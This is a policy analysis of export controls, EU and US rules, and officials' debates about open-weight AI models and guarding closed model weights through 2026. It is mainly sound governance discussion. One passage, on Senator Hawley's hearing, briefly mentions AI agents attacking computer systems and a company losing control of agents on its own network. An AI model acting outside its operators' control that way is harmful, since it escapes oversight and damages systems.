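Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open-weight model that had used 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. An American developer would therefore have needed a licence, which it would probably have been refused, to give a powerful model's weights to one Indian company, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The bureau promised to keep monitoring open-weight models in case the risks grew.

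#### How the strongest open model moved the threshold

The rule also exempted some closed models. The bureau reasoned that anyone planning harm would have "no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models" once people could download a better model.

The legal text compared computing power instead of comparing the models' abilities directly. An exporter would identify the most capable published model, using a combination of common benchmarks, and estimate how many operations someone would need to train an equally capable one with the most efficient published methods. A closed model that had taken fewer operations than that needed no licence. In effect:

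licence threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations needed to match the best published model

Suppose matching the best published model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A company that had used 2 × 10²⁶ could export its closed model without a licence, even if secret training methods had made it better than the published one. A company that had used 4 × 10²⁶ would need one, even if its training had gone badly and its model was worse. In both cases the legal text departs from the bureau's reason for the exemption.

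The threshold could only rise, because the bureau specified that the number of operations should not fall as training methods improved. A single strong open release could therefore permanently exempt some closed models from control.

A company could also retrain a published model, keep the result secret and still export it without a licence. It would lose the exemption only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The limit is therefore at least about five times the number of operations OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

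#### A slow repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had only begun to rescind the rule, and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

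The bureau sent a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In November it issued a different rule that formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) also describes the new rule as a reversal.

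The November rule is mainly about chips. It requires licences for advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't mention model weights. The United States therefore no longer appears to have an export control written specifically for them. Chip controls still limit the hardware that a thief could use to exploit stolen weights.

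### The European exemption

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a simpler exemption. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits its Safety and Security chapter to general-purpose models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters said they expected it to cover about 5 to 15 developers. They explained that the Act defines systemic risk as arising from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act also sets a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

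Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect these models, and the buildings and equipment that hold them, well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download. Otherwise the duty lasts until the weights are available for download or the developer has securely deleted them.

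#### When a competitor publishes a slightly stronger model

Suppose that Firm A guards a model and Firm B publishes one that is slightly better overall. The scores below are invented:

| Test | A's guarded model | B's published model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability index | 158 | 160 |
| Hacking tasks solved | 60% | 66% |
| Laboratory problems solved | 45% | 38% |

A could argue that its model is inferior because it has the lower overall score. An official could reply that A's model is better at laboratory work, so a thief would gain something that B's model doesn't offer. It is unclear from the exemption whether a model has to be inferior overall or in every important skill.

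The official's reading better fits the commitment's purpose, which is to keep particular dangers at an acceptable level. The problem is also realistic, because gpt-oss had this kind of mixed record against Chinese open models in OpenAI's biology tests.

A small overall lead may not be enough, because benchmark scores are uncertain. If the two models are equally capable, A's model isn't inferior, so A still has to guard it.

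If A qualifies, it no longer has to meet Commitment 6 for that model, but it still has to meet the rest of the chapter, including the duty to keep the model's overall systemic risk acceptable. Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk. A could point to the Code as evidence that it complies, but the Act has no matching exemption.

A's stronger models also remain covered. If A keeps them on the same network as the exempt model, it can't remove much of that network's security. The exempt model would be covered again if A improved it enough to match B's.

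#### What the exemption overlooks

The comparison with free models makes sense for theft but not for tampering, which is just as harmful when a better model is free. Commitment 6 covers A's cybersecurity as a whole, so the exemption also removes protection against tampering.

Leaked weights could also trigger the exemption, because it depends on whether people can download a model's weights and doesn't require the owner's consent. If a thief posted a leading model's weights online, the duty to guard that model would end, which is reasonable, but every developer with a weaker model could also claim the exemption because of one company's security failure.

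#### The exemption in 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on the exemption since then, and no company appears to have said publicly that it relies on the exemption.

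The exemption could already apply to some recent models, depending on which test is used to compare them. In Raschka's December comparison, the free Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier, and roughly matched Fable 5.1. If overall scores on that index were the standard, Anthropic could claim the exemption for Fable 5 but not for its newest model. On private tests, however, open models are 8 to 10 months behind, so the Code would still require Anthropic to secure Fable 5.

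### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act has a separate exemption for open-source models, which covers paperwork rather than security. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation that Article 53 requires, but they still have to follow the copyright rules. As dig.watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

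OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably qualifies, because it has an open-source licence and took an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about half the EU's threshold. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't, because Meta's licence limits commercial use.

Meta's model may also be above the EU's computing threshold. The Diffusion Rule included a standard formula for estimating training operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

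Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token. By this formula, Meta would have reached the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about 400 trillion. Developers have reported training on tens of trillions of tokens, so the model could well fall between the two. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, possibly by a lot.

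A company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must still follow the documentation rules, but the Code no longer requires it to guard those weights. It must also still show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is harder once anyone can remove the model's safeguards.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

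The law doesn't define "unreleased", which leaves unclear whether the duty covers a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which the public can use but whose weights OpenAI has not released. The most natural reading is that it does, since "unreleased" describes the weights and not the product. On any reading, the duty ends for a model once its developer publishes the model's weights.

A large developer also has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model, whether it offers the model as a service or as a free download.

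SB 53 does not exempt a closed model because someone else has published a better one. It lets a developer disregard the danger from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the source is not another AI model. An American developer can dismiss the risk of its model giving out instructions for making a weapon if those instructions are in a library book, but not on the ground that a free Chinese model already gives them out.

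California's law sets no minimum level of security, however, so companies can still use their own frameworks to make security depend on what is already public. A company whose published framework has a clause like Google's could relax its security after a competitor's release and still meet California's requirement to follow that framework.

AGORA's text also shows a gap in the law's reporting rules. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but someone accessing weights without authorisation, altering them or stealing them counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a state stole a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would not have to report it under that provision. Companies may also remove details from their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity, which is reasonable but makes their promises harder to check.

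New York's RAISE Act is the closest parallel. The version the legislature first passed required large developers to describe how they protect models within their control, which would not include copies on other people's machines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites or apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

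China's draft exemption for technology that is already public is narrower than the American exemption for published weights. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer could publish a new model without permission. The Chinese draft's mention of simplified licensing suggests that a developer might need some form of approval to publish restricted technology for the first time. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

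### Do the exemptions encourage companies to publish?

The European exemption gives a company little reason to publish a model. Most of the relief goes to competitors with weaker models, who give up nothing, while the publisher may lose sales. The publisher no longer has to guard the released model or its own weaker ones, but it still has to protect its best model, which is the expensive part of security. A company would need another reason to publish, such as attracting developers to its products.

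The exemption from Commitment 6 helps a company most when its best model is weaker than one whose weights are public, because the commitment may then cover none of the company's models. It also gives companies near that threshold a reason to choose tests on which their models look weak. The EU could reduce this incentive by naming the tests in advance and exempting only models that are weaker in every dangerous capability.

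For a very capable model, the rest of the Code is a stronger reason to withhold the weights, because if the developer released them, it would have to keep the risk acceptable without its filters and account monitoring.

The Diffusion Rule would have rewarded publishers more directly, because a developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could have published them instead. Few companies would have given away their best model to get around the licence requirement, since the customer would then not have needed to pay for it. The rule mattered more to companies that already wanted to publish, because it left them free to do so.

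American policy still favours open release in one respect. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework excludes open-weight models. Park argues in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that this gives developers of open models an advantage, because closed models face 30-day reviews. Unlike the European exemption, this exclusion benefits the publisher itself. But companies can decline a voluntary review, and a 30-day delay is a weak reason to give up the exclusive use of a valuable model.

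Companies in one country can also change the duties of companies in another. China's Moonshot publishes the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it largely determines which American models the European exemption could cover. If China's final rules slowed such releases, models already weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep their exemption, because nobody can recall Kimi's weights. Newer American models would take longer to qualify, so their developers would have to guard them for longer.

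## How have policymakers read the releases?

American officials have argued about open-weight models for several years and have promised to help companies protect their best AI, but they have mostly treated the two as separate subjects. Few have commented publicly on companies that publish some weights and guard others. The best evidence of their views comes from two policy documents, a dispute over Chinese models in July 2026, and a few bills and hearings.

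### The 2024 advice to wait

On July 30, 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for now. President Biden had asked the department the previous year to consult experts on the benefits and risks. Alan Davidson, an assistant secretary of commerce, said "we recognize the importance of open systems", according to PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, according to Straight Arrow News' *White House says no need to restrict “open-source” artificial intelligence*. It recommended monitoring the risks so that the government could act if they grew.

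The combination of publishing and guarding was still unusual. Of the three companies, only Google did both at the time, with Gemma and Gemini.

### The AI Action Plan supports both

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The plan lists both "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" and "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" among its goals. According to a copy posted by Chiang, three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser.

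The administration supported open models for several reasons. According to a passage that Interconnects reproduced, startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. Open models could also become global standards in some fields, which would give them "geostrategic value" (quoted in FedScoop), and the administration wanted those standards to be American. It also told NIST, the US standards agency, to check whether leading Chinese models follow Communist Party directives, as CSET noted.

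The part of the plan on protection deals with a different problem, helping developers defend their technology against hackers and insiders. The administration wrote there about balancing the spread of advanced AI against national security but did not explain how open weights fit in.

Its most relevant statement, in the passage on open models, is that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer". The government would thus encourage companies to release models openly, help them secure the ones they kept closed, and let them decide which to release.

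Companies can follow that policy without contradiction, but if the theft of a model would endanger the country, it is hard to see why its owner should be free to publish the same weights. The administration could answer that companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish their best models. That is usually true, but relying on it makes national security depend on business decisions that can change, as Meta's did twice in 2026.

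Senators had a chance to ask about this seven weeks later, when Kratsios appeared before a Senate subcommittee to discuss the plan. The record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), includes opening statements from four senators, who talked about energy, research funding, exports and competition with China. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, listed five priorities for legislation, including faster permits for data centres and limits on state AI laws. None of the four mentioned open models or weight security in those statements.

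### The dispute over Chinese models in July 2026

The debate became much more heated when Moonshot published Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Administration officials were also accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models. Kratsios said on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable and called the theft of US technology "unacceptable".

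Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, discussed possible measures against Chinese developers of open models for weeks, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

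None of these options would have stopped OpenAI, Google or Meta from publishing weights. The officials were much more worried about where models came from than about open weights themselves. On July 21 Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that no detailed safety standards for American models existed yet.

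According to the same Axios report, OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, though OpenAI has an open model of its own. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, and that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI had not explained how such a framework would work, so officials could not tell which models it thought were safe to publish, apart from the ones it had already released.

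#### Who signed the open letter

On Friday, July 24, a group of technology companies published a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft organised it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X.

Companies kept adding their names to the letter, so reports differ on whether OpenAI signed it. On the afternoon of July 24, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories and found OpenAI, Google and Anthropic missing. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), dated the same day, gives 32 signatories, including OpenAI. The next day, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed. Google had joined by Monday, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not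 support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described OpenAI and Google as having signed after first abstaining. PPC Land's report on that Monday's events gives 77 signatories, and Willison counted 235 on August 2.

The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

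They also wrote that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns, and that targeted laws should address them. A company could therefore sign the letter and still guard its own best weights. The letter contains no test for when a model is too dangerous to publish, although OpenAI, Google and Meta each have one in their own rules. All three asked the government not to restrict open releases too early, without saying when a restriction would be justified.

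#### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei responded on July 27 in a post for Anthropic, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would do little for security because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

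He asked for three other measures. The first was to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop smuggling. The second was a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He said distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. The third was mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities.

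Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

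His proposal would give officials something the Action Plan lacks, a way to judge the companies' releases. If a model passed, its developer could publish it, and if it failed, the result would also show why the weights need guarding. Yet his three measures did not include stronger weight security, even though he feared above all that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States, and stealing weights could help such a government at least as much as distillation.

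### The administration drops the bans

The Decoder reports that the administration turned to making American open models more competitive after the outcry from technology companies. Industry officials did not expect tough measures before the Chinese president's visit in September.

The administration had considered and put aside similar ideas before. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), in 2025 it discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials had also considered a public advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

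In early August the White House showed companies the voluntary review framework, which exempts open-weight models. People familiar with the framework told the *Wall Street Journal* that only developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be expected to submit them (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). They thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta might not. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

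Under the framework, Google would therefore be expected to submit a new Gemini with strong hacking abilities for review, but could publish an equally capable Gemma without one. This reverses the usual safety reasoning, since Google could repair or withdraw Gemini after release but not Gemma. The exemption may do little harm while American open models are much weaker than closed ones. The government's testing centre, CAISI, can also examine an open model after its release, though by then people will have downloaded it.

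The administration has not explained the exemption in any public document. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House would share the details only with selected companies. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the secrecy disappointing, and that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later.

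Lobbying continued because of that possibility. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Two bills in Congress

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft law on frontier AI, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which puts its rules for frontier developers first. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would have GAO, Congress's auditor, examine both the measures protecting model weights and the security of the "open-source ecosystem". "Open-source ecosystem" probably refers mainly to open-source software. Even so, the audit could give Congress independent evidence of how well companies guard their weights. Congress now has to rely largely on the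 companies themselves for that information.

A House subcommittee approved a narrower bill on September 1. The bill, from Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, would have the Commerce Department promote the use of American open models at home and abroad. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It would compare those models with American open models on cost, capability, performance and how widely people use them (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

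As his office describes the bill, only the foreign models would get the risk assessment. But a model's country of origin makes no difference to someone who wants help with a weapon, and officials could ask the same questions about Muse Spark Open. The office doesn't mention guarding closed models either.

### Is the danger overstated?

No American official appears to have argued in public that the companies' own releases show their warnings to be exaggerated.

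Sacks comes closest to arguing that the releases undercut developers' case for weight security. In October 2025, responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of a strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He cited Anthropic's lobbying as evidence, not any release of weights.

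NTIA's 2024 report gives only limited support to the view that open-weight releases undercut the case for costly weight security. NTIA found too little evidence to justify a restriction, which is a reason to wait, and it wanted the government to keep monitoring because it thought the evidence might change.

### One national aim

Kratsios has publicly supported both releasing open models and guarding closed ones. He signed a plan to encourage American open models and protect American AI, and a year later he condemned Moonshot for allegedly taking what Anthropic had kept closed. On this view, open models spread American technology abroad and closed models keep the country ahead, so both practices serve the same goal.

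Other officials have made parts of the same case. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters in July that the president's vision required "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). In a 2025 speech in Paris that Amodei quotes, Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

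This reading fits the companies' behaviour better than the others do, because it requires only that the guarded model be better than the published one, not that the published model be harmless or the guarded one catastrophic. The reading therefore supports security against foreign governments, the most expensive kind, even for a model that would be little use to a terrorist.

The administration has not followed its plan very consistently. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found that open-weight AI was missing from a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security in August 2026, a year after the plan had called open models geostrategically valuable. The plan also leaves companies free to publish a model that would give away the lead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained in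 September that what the government should do about increasingly capable open models had received surprisingly little attention. He wanted the government to make safer American open models a national priority.

### Safety warnings as a business strategy

Sacks holds this view most openly. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 he again accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that it can easily follow but startups and open-model developers cannot. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the *New York Times* that the July dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and was mostly about money and market power.

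Restrictions on open models would help companies that sell access to closed ones. The *Times* also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, both planning stock market listings, had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei's statement that he never sought a ban on open weights doesn't contradict that report, because limits on chips and distillation also restrict Chinese rivals.

But Sacks aims the charge at Anthropic, which doesn't release comparable weights and so avoids the apparent inconsistency. The charge fits OpenAI better in one respect, because OpenAI warned officials about open-weight models and then, within days, signed a letter defending them. That could still reflect a real distinction between weaker and stronger models. The other side had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents them computing power.

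The exemption for open models suggests that fear of a few dominant companies influenced the administration. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Chan inferred this from the policy, and officials have not confirmed it.

### Doubts about voluntary judgement

Legislators could also conclude that companies should not decide alone which weights to publish. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley came close to saying so in a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers, and somebody had soon posted the weights online. The senators criticised Meta's controls and asked how it had assessed the risks before the release. Poor judgement about publishing and poor weight security were the same failure in this case, because the leak came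 from a release that Meta had meant to limit to a few people.

Hawley returned to the wider issue on September 30, 2026, at a hearing he chaired on AI agents that attack computer systems. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he asked why developers should not be liable when their systems cause damage and summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The hearing followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so Hawley's evidence was a company losing control of agents on its own network.

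Liability would be harder to apply to a model whose weights are published. If a criminal removes the safeguards from Muse Spark Open and uses it in an attack, a court would have to decide how much of the harm was Meta's fault and how much came from changes Meta couldn't prevent. A company that expected to pay for such attacks would have a strong reason to test models more carefully before releasing their weights and to guard the weights it kept private.

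### Britain and the European Union

European and British officials have more directly addressed how open models affect the value of guarding closed ones. The EU did so through a security exemption in its Code of Practice, and the UK AI Security Institute did so by measuring the gap between open and closed models' hacking abilities.

Both approaches compare models from any developer, whether or not its releases are consistent with its warnings. Officials can therefore decide how much protection a model needs without first deciding whether they trust its developer.
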